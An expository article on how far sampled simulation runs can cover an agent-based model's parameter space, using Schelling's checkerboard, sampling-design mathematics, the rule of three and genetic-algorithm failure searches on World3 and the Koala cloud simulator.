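# The limits of parameter-space coverage in agent-based simulation

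## Agent-based models, their parameters and the regions where they fail

An agent-based model is a simulation that gives rules to individual agents and computes what follows from their interaction. The agents may stand for households, traders, drivers, animals or pieces of software, and in some recent models a large language model makes their decisions. *Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science* (Epstein, 2006) lists epidemics, traffic jams, stock-price series and wealth distributions among the things researchers have simulated this way. In the typical model it describes, the agents differ from one another, have no central controller, and act on simple rules and what they can observe nearby.

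The behaviour of an agent-based model depends on its settings, such as how many agents there are, how far they see and how readily they change what they do. Even a small model allows more combinations of settings than anyone can run. Researchers therefore run a sample, and the combinations they leave out may be the ones in which the modelled system breaks down. Cheap computing lets researchers run more combinations, but it also lets them build models with more settings to explore.

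### Schelling's checkerboard

Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, ran one of the earliest agent-based models by hand, moving counters on a board. The board had 208 squares, in 13 rows and 16 columns. He placed 138 counters of two colours on it at random and left the other squares blank. Each counter is an agent with a single rule. If fewer than half of its neighbours on the eight surrounding squares share its colour, it counts as discontented and moves to the nearest blank square where at least half of its neighbours would share its colour.

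At the start, 43 agents were discontented. Schelling moved them one at a time, then moved any agents those moves had made discontented, until all were content. No agent on this board objects to a neighbourhood that is half one colour and half the other. Yet on one of the finished boards, an average of about five in six neighbours of agents of one colour shared their colour, and four in five for the other colour, up from roughly half at the start. The number of agents with no neighbour of the opposite colour had risen from 13 to 54. These figures are the model's output, which is whatever the modeller decides to measure.

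The share of like neighbours that agents demand, set here at one half, is a parameter (an adjustable setting), and the result is sensitive to it. When Schelling lowered the share to about one third, agents ended with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one. When it was one half or more, they ended with more than four.

### Parameters, structure and the random seed

A modeller can vary three kinds of thing, the most obvious being numerical parameters: the share of like neighbours that agents require, the share of squares left empty, the ratio of one colour to the other, and the size of the neighbourhood.

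Structural choices concern the rules, the network through which agents meet, and the order in which they act. In Schelling's model, agents move only when discontented. *The Third State of the Schelling Model of Residential Dynamics* (2009) builds on an analysis in which Vinkovic and Kirman sort relocation rules by their effect. If agents move only to a better place, the pattern stalls, like a solid, once nobody can find one. If they may also move to a place that is just as good, the pattern keeps shifting, like a liquid, even though the numerical parameters are the same.

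Networks also matter. *Effects of Interaction Topology and Activation Regime in Several Multi-Agent Systems* runs a model of retirement behaviour on random networks, regular lattices and the "small-world" networks in between, and finds important differences in key outputs. The evidence on the order of events is mixed. Schelling found that the order of moves changed the particular pattern a great deal but its general character very little. In a doctoral dissertation, *Who Goes First?* (2014), Kenneth Comer rebuilt three published models from separate fields and tried several orders of activation on each. Some differences were merely statistical, while others changed the outcome substantially. Comer notes that modellers often fail to describe the order they used.

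Different structural choices can also produce the same kind of behaviour. Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience*, compared 54 variants of Schelling's rules and found only three classes of large-scale behaviour. Their comparison also shows that the distinction between parameters and structure depends partly on how a model is coded, since a modeller can code a choice of rule as a switch and vary it like any other setting. The distinction matters in practice because it is easy to vary a number and leave the rules unchanged.

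The random seed is the number that starts a computer's pseudo-random generator and so fixes every chance event in a run, such as the initial scatter of agents. Schelling used dice and a table of random digits for the same purpose. Two runs with the same parameters and rules but different seeds can end differently. The order of moves is part of a model's structure if the modeller prescribes it, but depends on the seed if the program draws it at random.

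### Configurations, regimes and failure regions

A model's parameter space is the set of all combinations of values that its adjustable settings can take. A configuration is one such combination, and a run is one execution of the model with one configuration and one seed.

Gauvin, Vannimenus and Nadal (2009), in *Phase diagram of a Schelling segregation model*, mapped a space with two parameters. The first is the tolerance, the largest share of unlike neighbours that an agent accepts, so a high tolerance means a low demand for like neighbours. The second is the vacancy density, the share of empty squares. Unlike in Schelling's model, contented agents also move, and agents may jump to any acceptable vacancy on the board.

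On boards with few vacancies they found three regimes, or regions of parameter space in which the model behaves in one qualitative way (physicists call these phases). At low tolerance nobody moves, because no vacancy is acceptable to anyone, and the initial mixture persists. At middling tolerance the colours separate into two large clusters. At high tolerance almost every vacancy suits almost everyone, and the colours stay mixed while the agents keep moving. *Aging effects in Schelling Segregation Model* (Abella, San Miguel and Ramasco, 2022) studied the same variant with only 0.5 per cent of the squares vacant and placed the segregated regime between tolerances of 0.5 and 0.75.

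A failure region is the set of configurations in which the modelled system does something its users would count as failure, so it depends on what those users care about. In the frozen regime, where tolerance and vacancies are both low, Abella and colleagues found that a large majority of agents were still unsatisfied once a run had settled. This regime is the failure region for users who care whether agents find somewhere acceptable to live. A planner who wants to avoid segregation would draw the failure region around the segregated regime instead.

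Coverage is how much of the parameter space a set of runs has sampled, and the term means little without a stated measure. One could divide the plane of tolerance and vacancy density into cells, for instance, and calculate the share that contain at least one run. A study could reach 100 per cent on that measure with a single seed in each cell.

### Choosing which configurations to run

A full grid, one of a few standard designs, takes several values of each parameter and runs every combination, so seven tolerances and ten vacancy densities make 70 configurations. That is manageable with two parameters, but each further parameter multiplies the number of configurations by the number of values tried for it.

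One-at-a-time variation needs far fewer configurations, 16 in the same example, because the modeller changes a single parameter while all others stay at their baseline values. But it can miss behaviour that appears only when two parameters change together, as the results of Gauvin and colleagues show. From a baseline with a tolerance of one half and half the squares vacant, lowering the tolerance alone never freezes the board, because the frozen regime does not exist at that vacancy density. Filling the board until only 5 per cent of squares are vacant, with the tolerance left at one half, gives ordinary segregation. Freezing requires both changes, and no run in this design makes both.

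A random sample draws each configuration independently, so it can reach combinations that one-at-a-time variation excludes, but it may leave gaps by chance. A Latin hypercube sample spreads the points more evenly by dividing every parameter's range into equal slices and putting exactly one point in each slice. With two parameters and ten points, the sample looks like ten rooks on a ten-by-ten chessboard, none of which attacks another. This method guarantees an even spread along each parameter, but not across combinations of parameters. All ten points may lie on the diagonal that runs from low tolerance and many vacancies to high tolerance and few vacancies, which leaves the frozen corner empty.

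### Five ways to miss a failure

Whichever design a modeller picks, a failure can escape in five ways, and the checkerboard supplies an example of each.

1. Too few runs fall in the failure region. The region may be small, or the runs sparse. Sharp boundaries make this worse. Gauvin and colleagues found that on boards with few vacancies the measured segregation jumps from near zero to near its maximum as the tolerance crosses out of the frozen regime. Runs just outside the frozen corner look healthy, so they give little warning of what lies next to them. How many runs it takes to hit a region of a given size is a mathematical question, and the answer worsens quickly as parameters multiply.

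2. The failure region lies outside the ranges that the modeller chose. Schelling usually left about 30 per cent of his squares blank, because a fuller board gives agents little choice of where to go. In the variant of Gauvin and colleagues, freezing persists to higher tolerances as the board fills up. At some tolerances, then, a board with a quarter of its squares vacant segregates and a nearly full one freezes. A study of that variant confined to Schelling's usual vacancy level would report those tolerances as free of freezing, however many runs it made.

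3. The failure depends on a factor that the model fixes or lacks. Abella and colleagues added what they call aging: the longer an agent has been satisfied where it lives, the less likely it is to move. After *τ* time steps of satisfaction its chance of moving, when its turn comes, is 1/(*τ* + 2). One might expect such inertia to hinder the formation of clusters. In their simulations the mixed regime vanished, and the board segregated even at the highest tolerances. For a planner who counts segregation as failure, tolerances above 0.75 are safe in the model without aging and unsafe in the model with it, and no exploration of the first model could have revealed this.

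4. The failure occurs only under rare seeds. Schelling remarked that nothing guarantees every agent a suitable blank square, although with his numbers it "usually turns out" that each finds one. The exceptions belong to the same configuration as the successes, and only the initial scatter or the order of moves separates them. If one seed in a thousand strands an agent, ten runs at that configuration have about a 1 per cent chance of showing it. Abella and colleagues averaged 50,000 runs at each setting for their main results, which is feasible for a model this small.

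5. Nobody records the output that would show the failure. Gauvin and colleagues measured segregation by the sizes of one-colour clusters, *s* = (2/*N*²) Σ *n*², where *N* is the number of agents, *n* is the number in a cluster, and the sum runs over all clusters. Two clusters that each hold half the agents give *s* = 1; many small clusters give a value near zero. The measure is low in the mixed regime, where nearly everyone is content, and equally low in the frozen regime, where most agents are stuck in places they dislike. To tell the two apart the researchers had to record a second quantity, the share of vacancies that agents of one colour would refuse. The first measure also went wrong on sparse boards. With half the squares vacant, one-colour districts were plain to the eye while *s* stayed very small, because blank squares cut each district into fragments. Only after the researchers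 had regrouped the squares at a coarser scale did *s* come close to 1.

More runs help with thin sampling and rare seeds, but they don't help with the other three problems until the modeller widens a range, changes the model or measures something new. The existing runs may contain no sign that any of these changes is needed.

### Failure in the model and failure in the world

Exploring a checkerboard model's parameter space can show where the model fails by freezing, but not whether any town behaves that way. In Epstein's account, a run with a given seed is strictly a deduction from the program and its inputs, because a computer generates random numbers by a deterministic procedure. A thousand more runs would only add deductions from the same assumptions, without checking those assumptions against a town.

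Either kind of failure can occur without the other. Freezing may be an artefact of a rule that makes agents refuse every square that falls short of their demand. Schelling ran an experiment with agents on a line who could travel only a limited distance. He let those who could find no place with four like neighbours out of eight settle for three. Everyone ended up with at least four, because the places where agents settled for less grew into clusters. Real households presumably compromise too, so a planner who took the model's freezing as a prediction might guard against something that could not happen.

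A town can also segregate for reasons that no setting of Schelling's model represents. Schelling left out organised discrimination and the economic processes that separate rich from poor, and he allowed that the mechanism he did study might be the least important of the three. He also warned that his quantities refer "exclusively to an artificial checkerboard", though he thought that comparisons, such as the effect of making a minority smaller, might carry over to some extent. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online research note, praises the model's beauty but denies that the model has anything to do with how racial segregation arose in America.

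Epstein argues that a set of rules that reproduces an observed pattern is only a candidate explanation of it, since quite different rules may reproduce the pattern equally well. Choosing between them requires evidence about how individual agents behave, which he suggests might come from laboratory experiments in psychology.

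## How much of a parameter space a finite number of runs can cover

A full grid is the most thorough of the standard designs and the first to need too many runs. It has *k*ᵈ configurations for *k* values of each of *d* parameters. Norton, in *An Introduction to Sensitivity Assessment of Simulation Models*, takes the case of 5 values for each of 10 parameters. That grid has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 configurations, which take over 16 weeks at one second per run. Even with only three values per parameter, two extremes and a midpoint, 20 parameters make almost 3.5 billion configurations, or about 110 years of computing at the same speed. A computer a thousand times as fast could run Norton's grid with only four more parameters in the same 16 weeks, because each added parameter multiplies the number of runs by five.

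A grid can also miss a large failure region. Five values spaced evenly from one end of a parameter's range to the other leave gaps of a quarter of the range. If the model fails whenever one parameter lies in a particular fifth of its range, that fifth may fall between two of the values, and all 9,765,625 runs then miss a region that fills 20 per cent of the space. Placing the values at the midpoints of five equal slices prevents this, but the grid could still miss a failure confined to a tenth of the range.

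### One-at-a-time variation and the inscribed sphere

Varying one parameter at a time avoids exponential growth in the number of runs. With five values for each of ten parameters, it needs 41 runs, one for the baseline and four more for each parameter. In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), Saltelli and Annoni proved geometrically that those runs can reach only a small part of the parameter space.

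Rescaling every parameter to run from 0 to 1 turns the parameter space into a cube of volume 1, with one dimension per parameter. If the baseline is at the centre and the design changes only one parameter at a time, every configuration is at most ½ away from the centre. All the configurations therefore lie within the sphere that just touches the faces of the cube, and none lies near the corners, where several parameters take extreme values together.

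The volume of that sphere, and so its share of the cube, is

*V* = π^(*d*/2) / (2ᵈ × Γ(1 + *d*/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole (for a whole number *n*, Γ(*n* + 1) = *n*!). In two dimensions the share is π/4, or 79 per cent. In three it is π/6, or 52 per cent. In ten it is π⁵/(1,024 × 120), or 0.25 per cent. The rest of the volume is out towards the corners, which become both more numerous and more remote as parameters are added. A ten-dimensional cube has 1,024 corners, each about 1.58 from the centre, while the middle of a face is still only 0.5 away.

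Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, conclude that moving ten factors one at a time leaves over 99.75 per cent of the space unexplored. They point out that the design's points form only a "hypercross", a set of lines through the centre, so almost all of the remaining 0.25 per cent, a sphere around that centre, is unexplored too. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), a philosophical work on cosmology, makes the same point about arguments that the universe is fine-tuned for life, which typically vary one physical constant at a time.

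When there are many parameters, the sphere fills so little of the cube that one-at-a-time variation cannot reach most combinations, but how much a modeller fails to learn as a result depends on the model. Adding eight parameters that have no effect on the output to a two-parameter model reduces the sphere's share of the cube from 79 to 0.25 per cent, yet one-at-a-time variation reveals as much about the model as before. If a model is linear, the lines through the centre are enough to predict its output everywhere, however small the sphere's share.

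If a failure occurs only when each of several parameters lies in a particular range, varying one parameter at a time can reach it only from a baseline where at most one of those parameters is outside its range. *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), in the university research bulletin UABDivulga, gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive for a particular combination of inputs, which changing one input at a time would miss.

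A modeller can extend the method to pairs of parameters. By Norton's count, a model with ten parameters needs 11 runs to test a small change in each one, and 55 more to estimate how every pair interacts and how each parameter's individual effect curves. But the estimates hold only near the baseline, and they assume that the output has no jumps or kinks. Failures often come with jumps, such as the one at the edge of the checkerboard's frozen regime.

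Saltelli and colleagues mention three reasons why modellers change one factor at a time: the cause of any change in output is then obvious, modellers trust their baseline and prefer to stay near it, and a model is more likely to crash or misbehave when more factors change. For someone looking for failures, the third is a reason to change several factors together, and Saltelli and colleagues remark that analyses which do so usually find errors in the model.

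### The chance that every random run misses

Random sampling can reach any combination of parameter values, but a finite number of runs may miss the failure region. Let *p* be that region's share of the volume of the parameter space, and suppose for now that every run inside it fails. A configuration drawn at random misses the region with probability 1 − *p*. Because the draws are independent, *n* runs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

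To have a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit, the modeller needs (1 − *p*)ⁿ to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so about 3/*p* runs are enough. A region that fills one thousandth of the space needs about 3,000 runs.

Software testers use the same formulas, with a program's possible inputs in place of configurations. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) gives the chance of at least one failure in *n* tests, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the average number of tests up to the first failure, 1/*p*. The average is a poor guide to how many runs to plan, because a modeller who stops after 1/*p* runs still has about a 37 per cent chance of having seen no failure.

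The calculation can also be reversed to find how large a failure region a set of clean runs might have missed. If *n* random runs show no failure, then with 95 per cent confidence the failure region fills no more than about 3/*n* of the space, since a larger one would have produced at least one failure 95 times in 100. Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it has appeared in the medical literature since 1975, and drug companies use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never occurred in their trials. The true figure may be far lower than the limit, or zero. For a simulation, 1,000 clean runs are compatible with a failure region of up to 0.3 per cent of the space. Another 9,000 clean runs would lower the limit to 0.03 per cent.

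Modellers rarely know *p* beforehand. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about faulty software, where the share and shape of the failing inputs are fixed before testing but unknown to the tester. So modellers have to decide how small a region is still worth finding, and run enough configurations to be likely to find one that size.

### Why the number of parameters does not matter by itself

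The miss probability depends on *p* and *n* but not on *d*. Adding parameters makes failures harder to find only if the failures depend on the added parameters.

If a model fails when each of six parameters lies in a particular 20 per cent of its range, the failure region's share of the space is 0.2⁶ = 0.000064, and a 95 per cent chance of hitting it takes about 47,000 runs. If the failure depends on only two parameters in this way, the share is 0.04 and about 74 runs are enough. This is true even if the model has 100 parameters, because the failure region extends across the full range of the other 98, so they don't reduce its share. A full grid with five values of each of the 100 parameters would have about 8 × 10⁶⁹ configurations.

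The table gives the number of random runs needed for a 95 per cent chance of a hit, assuming that every run inside the region fails.

| The model fails when | Share of the space, *p* | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 parameters each lie in a given 20% of their range | 0.04 | 74 |
| 1 parameter lies in a given 1% of its range | 0.01 | 299 |
| 7 parameters each lie in a given half of their range | 0.0078 | 382 |
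| 6 parameters each lie in a given 20% of their range | 0.000064 | about 47,000 |
| 20 parameters each lie in a given half of their range | 0.00000095 | about 3.1 million |

A failure that requires one parameter to fall within a particular hundredth of its range takes about as many runs to find as one that requires seven parameters each to fall within a particular half of their ranges. If the failure requires this of 20 parameters, finding it takes far more runs.

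Structural choices enter the calculation in the same way. Suppose the two-parameter failure appears only on one of four possible networks and under one of three activation orders. If the modeller draws the network and the order at random along with the numerical parameters, *p* falls from 0.04 to 0.04/12, and the number of runs needed rises from 74 to about 900. If the modeller fixes either the network or the order at a value that avoids the failure, *p* is zero and no number of runs will find it.

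How much a finite number of runs can cover therefore depends on the model's effective dimension, the number of parameters or combinations of parameters that govern the output being studied. This can be much smaller than the number of settings in the program. Models often have "stiff" combinations of parameters that change the output strongly and "sloppy" ones that hardly change it. Covering arrays, which are test plans that include every combination of values of any two or three parameters, rely on each failure depending on the values of only a few parameters.

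If a modeller knew which parameters had little or no effect on the output, a full grid over the rest might become feasible. *Exploring multi-dimensional spaces* (2015) describes how to look for such parameters with variance-based sensitivity analysis, which divides an output's variance among the parameters and their combinations. The modeller can then fix the unimportant parameters at any value and explore a smaller space.

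This step is risky when the aim is to find failures because, as Norton notes, variance averages over the whole range of every parameter and hides local detail. Suppose an output varies evenly between 0 and 1 for reasons unconnected with the six parameters above, and jumps by 1 inside their failure region. The jump accounts for less than 0.1 per cent of the output's variance, so an analysis of that variance would class all six parameters as unimportant. A modeller who then fixed them at ordinary values would probably miss the failure in every later run. A model's failures can therefore have a higher effective dimension than its usual behaviour.

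### Failures that depend on the random seed

The calculation so far assumes that every run inside the failure region fails, but in an agent-based model the outcome may also depend on the random seed. If runs inside the six-parameter region fail one time in ten and runs elsewhere never fail, a single random run shows a failure with probability 0.000064 × 0.1 = 0.0000064. The number of runs needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure rises from about 47,000 to about 468,000. At one second per run, that is more than five days of computing instead of 13 hours.

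The modeller now has to choose between running new configurations and repeating old ones with new seeds. With 468,000 runs, all at different configurations, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 95 per cent. The chance drops to 86 per cent with ten runs at each of 46,800 configurations, and to 26 per cent with 100 runs at each of 4,680.

Repeats do worse than runs at new configurations because they all test the same point in the parameter space. Only about one configuration in 15,600 lies inside the failure region, and repeats at any other configuration are wasted. Inside the region, repeats raise the chance of seeing a failure at that configuration, but failures after the first add nothing to the search. New configurations are therefore always at least as good for discovery, provided they take no more resources to set up than repeats.

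A modeller who wants to know how often a configuration fails needs to run it repeatedly. One failure in one run shows that failure is possible but reveals little about its frequency. Ten failures in 100 repeats suggest a rate of 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 5 to 18 per cent. A hundred failures in 1,000 repeats narrow the interval to about 8 to 12 per cent. Repeats are also the only way to rule out a rare failure at a given configuration. By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is still 10 per cent after 30 repeats without a failure.

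Binois, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Replication or exploration?*, study the same choice, but their aim is to predict a simulation's average output accurately over the whole parameter space. They use a surrogate model, a fast statistical model trained on some of the runs. Repeats help because any variation in output at a fixed configuration must be noise. In one illustration, a surrogate already has results from five configurations, and they calculate where a sixth run would reduce its average error most. Whether it is best to repeat one of the five or try a new configuration depends on the assumed pattern of noise. They make this choice afresh before each run. Their work doesn't justify repeats in general when searching for rare failures, because a surrogate with a small average error can still be badly wrong in a region that fills 0.0064 per cent of the space.

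A modeller can search for failures by running each configuration once, then run more seeds on the configurations that failed and on their neighbours. Fixing the number of seeds in advance at, say, 100 per configuration uses most of the runs on configurations that don't fail.

### What an even spread can gain

Norton warns that random points leave gaps of random size in the parameter space, some of them large. A Latin hypercube sample is more even because it places one point in each slice of each parameter's range, and one might hope it finds failures with far fewer runs.

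Take 100 points in two dimensions and a failure region in one corner that covers 10 per cent of each range, so that *p* = 0.01. Independent random points all miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37. For the Latin hypercube, divide each range into 100 slices. Exactly ten points lie in the ten columns that contain the corner, and each of them occupies a different row. The sample misses the corner if all ten avoid its ten rows. The first avoids them with probability 90/100. Given that, the second has 89 safe rows among the 99 still free, and so on down to 81 out of 91 for the tenth. The product

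90/100 × 89/99 × … × 81/91

is 0.33. So the even spread lowers the chance of missing the corner from 37 to 33 per cent.

In three dimensions the gain almost disappears. For a corner that covers 10 per cent of each of three ranges, 100 random points miss with probability 0.905 and a Latin hypercube sample of the same size with probability 0.904. Latin hypercube sampling is much better than random sampling at finding failures that depend on a single parameter. With 100 points, it always hits a band at least 2 per cent wide along one parameter, because the band must contain at least one of the 100 equal slices of the range, each of which contains one sample point. Random points miss a 2 per cent band 13 per cent of the time. This fits Norton's judgement that the method reveals irregular effects mainly when one or two parameters dominate.

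Better ways of spreading points exist, but without information about where failures lie, none can cut the average number of tests up to the first failure by more than 50 per cent compared with random testing. Chen and Merkel derived this limit in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness* (2008), and Chen, Kuo and colleagues explain the reasoning in *Adaptive Random Testing* (2009). If a tester knows the size, shape and orientation of a program's single connected failure region, but not its location, the best plan is to lay out a regular grid matched to the region and run its points in any order. Even this plan needs, on average, at least half as many tests as random testing to reach the first failure.

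The six-parameter region provides a check. A grid of five midpoints in each of the six parameters has 5⁶ = 15,625 points, and exactly one of them falls inside the region wherever it lies. Running the points in random order takes 7,813 runs on average to find the failure, while random sampling takes 15,625, just under twice as many. The limit applies to the average, and the grid saves more when the modeller wants a 95 per cent chance of finding the failure, which takes about 14,800 runs on the grid and about 47,000 at random. But to use this grid, the modeller has to know which six parameters matter. If the model has ten parameters and the modeller doesn't know which ones matter, the corresponding grid again has 9,765,625 points, while random sampling still takes only about 47,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance.

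Practical methods use less information than this ideal tester but come fairly close to the ceiling. Adaptive random testing draws several candidate inputs at random and runs the one farthest from all earlier tests. Chen and colleagues report that on 12 numerical programs with planted errors, it usually needed 30 to 50 per cent fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure. The gain depends on failures clustering together, because a passed test then makes failures at nearby inputs less likely. Studies of numerical programs support this assumption. In one study of control functions for nuclear reactors, nearly every fault produced failures in one connected region. The frozen regime of the checkerboard model is also connected.

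An optimal spread of points would halve the number of runs needed on average, but this saving is small compared with the growth in runs as failures depend on more conditions. If a failure already depends on several conditions, adding one that restricts it to a fifth of another parameter's range multiplies the number of runs by five. Larger savings require some knowledge of where failures are likely to be.

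### Volume depends on ranges and scales

The value of *p* depends on the parameter ranges the modeller chooses as well as on the model, although all these results treat it as a property of the model. Doubling the range of each of the six parameters, while the failure region stays where it is, reduces the region's share of the space by a factor of 64, from 0.000064 to 0.000001, and raises the number of runs needed from about 47,000 to about 3 million. Narrower ranges reduce the number of runs needed but may exclude the failure region entirely.

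The choice of scale has as large an effect. Suppose a parameter ranges from 0.001 to 1 and the model fails whenever the parameter is below 0.01. On an ordinary scale, the failing values take up 0.9 per cent of the range, and about 330 random runs are needed for a 95 per cent chance of hitting one. On a logarithmic scale, where each factor of ten gets equal room, they take up a third of the range, and eight runs are enough. Norton advises scaling parameters so that equal distances are equally significant, which means judging what each parameter does before the runs have shown it. Sampling the box also treats the parameters as independent. If two of them move together in reality, such as the size of a town and the length of its residents' journeys, much of the volume may consist of combinations that never occur.

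The probability of meeting a region in use therefore depends on which settings people choose, not on the region's share of the volume. Chen and colleagues distinguish uniform sampling, which the theory of random testing normally assumes, from sampling according to an operational profile, the pattern in which people use the software. Everyone may use settings from a region with a share of 0.000064 and none from a region that fills half the cube.

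With many parameters, uniform sampling also tests ordinary settings poorly. *Lecture notes on high-dimensional data* (2021) show that most of a high-dimensional cube's volume lies close to its surface, so few random points fall in the interior. With ten parameters, only one random configuration in 1,024 has every parameter in the middle half of its range, which is about 46 of 47,000 runs. If the system spends most of its time near the baseline, even a large, clean random sample has hardly tested the conditions under which it usually runs.

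A modeller can instead draw configurations in proportion to how often they occur in use. The formulas stay the same, but *p* becomes the probability that a configuration met in use lies in the failure region, and the rule of three puts an upper limit on it. Failure-free tests can support this kind of limit as evidence about a deployed system, but the limit holds only while the pattern of use stays as the modeller assumed. Rare combinations also get few runs, however severe the failures they produce.

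## Searches built to find failures in World3, a cloud simulator and the Artificial Anasazi model

Earlier runs can supply some of that knowledge if they record how badly the system did, not only whether it failed. If a few hundred random runs of a traffic model include some with unusually long queues, parameter settings close to those runs are a better place to look for gridlock than the rest of the parameter space. A genetic algorithm automates this kind of search. Engineers normally use it to find good designs. It breeds new candidates from the best ones so far, in loose imitation of natural selection. To find failures, a modeller reverses the score so that the algorithm breeds most from the configurations with the worst results.

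### How a genetic algorithm searches for failure

Mills, Dabrowski and colleagues at NIST, the US government's standards institute, used this method on a simulator called Koala in *Combining Genetic Algorithms & Simulation to Search for Failure Scenarios* (2013). Koala simulates a cloud service that rents virtual machines (computers that exist only as software) to users. A cloud controller receives the users' requests, and cluster controllers under it place the machines on physical computers called nodes. The team based the service on Amazon's EC2 and its internal workings on Eucalyptus, an open-source cloud system. Their search had six steps.

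1. The modellers give every parameter a minimum, a maximum and a step size, and the program writes each configuration as a string of bits. The time that Koala waits for a node to respond can be 30, 60 or 90 seconds, which takes two bits. A parameter with six possible values takes three. The whole configuration takes 334 bits.

2. The program draws a population of random configurations, 200 in this case, runs the simulator on each and gives it a score. Mills and colleagues scored each configuration by the proportion of arriving users whom the cloud failed to serve, which they call its anti-fitness.

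3. The program selects parents, favouring those with high anti-fitness. It also copies the 16 highest scorers into the next generation unchanged, so the search never loses the worst failures it has found.

4. It recombines the parents in pairs, cutting both strings at the same three points and swapping segments. If one parent has impatient users and the other has small clusters, a child may have both.

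5. It mutates the children by flipping each bit with a small probability, between 0.001 and 0.01 for Koala. In a string of 334 bits, that changes between 0.3 and 3 bits on average. Mutation can introduce values that neither parent had.

6. It scores the new population and repeats the cycle. After 200 generations, the Koala search also brought in a fresh batch of random configurations, which helps to keep a population from settling on one kind of failure.

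### When the score leads towards the failure

How much this saves depends on what happens to the score outside the failure region. Take again the region in which six parameters must each lie in a particular 20 per cent of their range, which random sampling needs 15,625 runs on average to hit. Suppose that the system gets a little worse with each condition it meets. Even a much cruder procedure than a genetic algorithm will then do. Start from a configuration that meets none of the conditions, redraw one parameter at random, and keep the new value unless the system does better with it. While *k* conditions remain unmet, each redraw has a chance of *k*/30 of meeting another one, so the average number of runs needed is

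30 × (1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) = 73.5.

If the model has another 94 parameters that make no difference, most redraws are wasted, but the average is still only 1,225.

Suppose the system works perfectly unless all six conditions hold. A configuration that meets five of them then gets the same score as one that meets none, so the genetic algorithm can't tell which configurations are closer to failure. It may do worse than random sampling, because copying and recombining parents produces similar configurations, which has much the same drawback as repeating one configuration.

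A score that does vary can also lead the search in the wrong direction. A cloud might serve slightly fewer users as its clusters shrink, but break down completely when they become so large that their controllers cannot keep up. A search that starts with clusters of ordinary size will then move towards smaller ones and find the minor weakness, but miss the breakdown at large sizes.

Calvez and Hutzler note in *Parameter Space Exploration of Agent-Based Models* that a small change to one parameter sometimes transforms an agent-based model's behaviour, and that some behaviour appears only under very specific conditions. Their example is a model of ants that lay a chemical trail on the way back from food. The ants exploit the food sources one after another when 40 per cent of the chemical spreads to neighbouring patches at each step and 15 per cent evaporates, but exploit them all at once when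 those figures are 60 and 20 per cent.

The choice of score is also harder than it is for most engineering problems, because a simulation has no natural end at which to measure the result. In a run that Calvez and Hutzler illustrate, lines of ants form and later disintegrate, so a program that looks for lines at the wrong time step finds none. They applied a genetic algorithm to the ant simulation with several scoring functions and got very different results from each. They were looking for settings that produce a wanted behaviour, but a search for failures has the same problem, because the failures it finds depend on the scoring function and on when the program applies it.

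### Breaking the conclusions of World3

The score can also measure how far a model departs from its published conclusion. John Miller proposed testing large simulation models this way in a 1996 Santa Fe Institute working paper and in *Active Nonlinear Tests (ANTs) of Complex Simulation Models* (1998), using an automatic search that tries to "break" what the model implies. "Nonlinear" refers to effects that do not simply add up, so changing two parameters together may do much more than the two separate changes would suggest.

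Miller's test case was World3, a simulation of the world's population, industry, food and resources. World3 is not an agent-based model, since it tracks totals and the flows between them rather than individual agents, but it also has more parameter combinations than anyone could run. Hayes (2012) describes its standard run, which covers 1900 to 2100 with every parameter at its default value. In that run, non-renewable resources run out by the mid-twenty-first century, and industry, food and population then fall steeply.

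Since the standard run already ends in collapse, a tester of World3 might look for settings under which the collapse comes much earlier or not at all. Either result would be a failure of the model's conclusion, not of the simulated world. Miller reports that his search uncovered "small, but powerful, nonlinear effects" that may point to vulnerabilities in the model. This matters most to people who rely on World3 for policy advice, because the standard run is a single trajectory and does not show how many others lie close to it.

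A failure found by search counts more against a model when the search could make only small changes to its parameters. A forecast has passed a fairly severe test if it reverses only when a birth rate is multiplied by ten, but it is of little use if changing a few uncertain parameters by a few per cent reverses it.

### Recovering a known failure of the Koala cloud

Miller had no agreed list of World3's hidden weaknesses against which to check his search. Mills and colleagues could check theirs against a known failure of Koala, which people had found by accident while working with the simulator and which two of the colleagues had already described.

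The failure is a leak of virtual machines. A lost message can leave a machine running without any user knowing about it. Such an orphan machine still takes up space on its node, and unless the cloud has a routine for removing orphans, they accumulate until the cloud has to turn users away. The team asked whether a genetic algorithm would find this failure without help.

The search could vary 129 parameters in Koala: 70 for behaviour, 22 for structure, 14 for asymmetries between components and 23 for component breakdowns. Each takes about six values, which gives about 6¹²⁹, or roughly 10¹⁰⁰, possible configurations. The search ran 200 configurations in each of 500 generations, 100,000 in all. This took 30 days on a computing cluster, or about 86 minutes per generation.

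Failures appeared within the first 100 to 200 generations. Over the whole search, 84 per cent of the configurations left at least half the users unserved. Only 8 per cent were duplicates, the same share that the program copied on purpose (16 in 200). Because the program bred configurations for their bad results, the 84 per cent is not an estimate of the share of all configurations that fail.

To see what the failures had in common, the team compared runs that left more than 70 per cent of users unserved with runs that left fewer than 15 per cent unserved. For each of 684 parameter values, they subtracted its frequency in the second group from its frequency in the first. One of the values most closely associated with failure was the setting that turns off control of the orphans that arise when the cloud creates machines. The opposite setting stood out among the successes, so the search had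 recovered the known failure.

This is good evidence that the method can work on a simulator of realistic size, but the test was easier than the figure of 10¹⁰⁰ suggests. The size of the space does not determine how hard a failure is to find. If the leak needs only the switch to be off and one particular value out of six for each of two other parameters, 215 random runs have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Measuring how much the genetic algorithm improved on random search would require a random sample of Koala's configurations.

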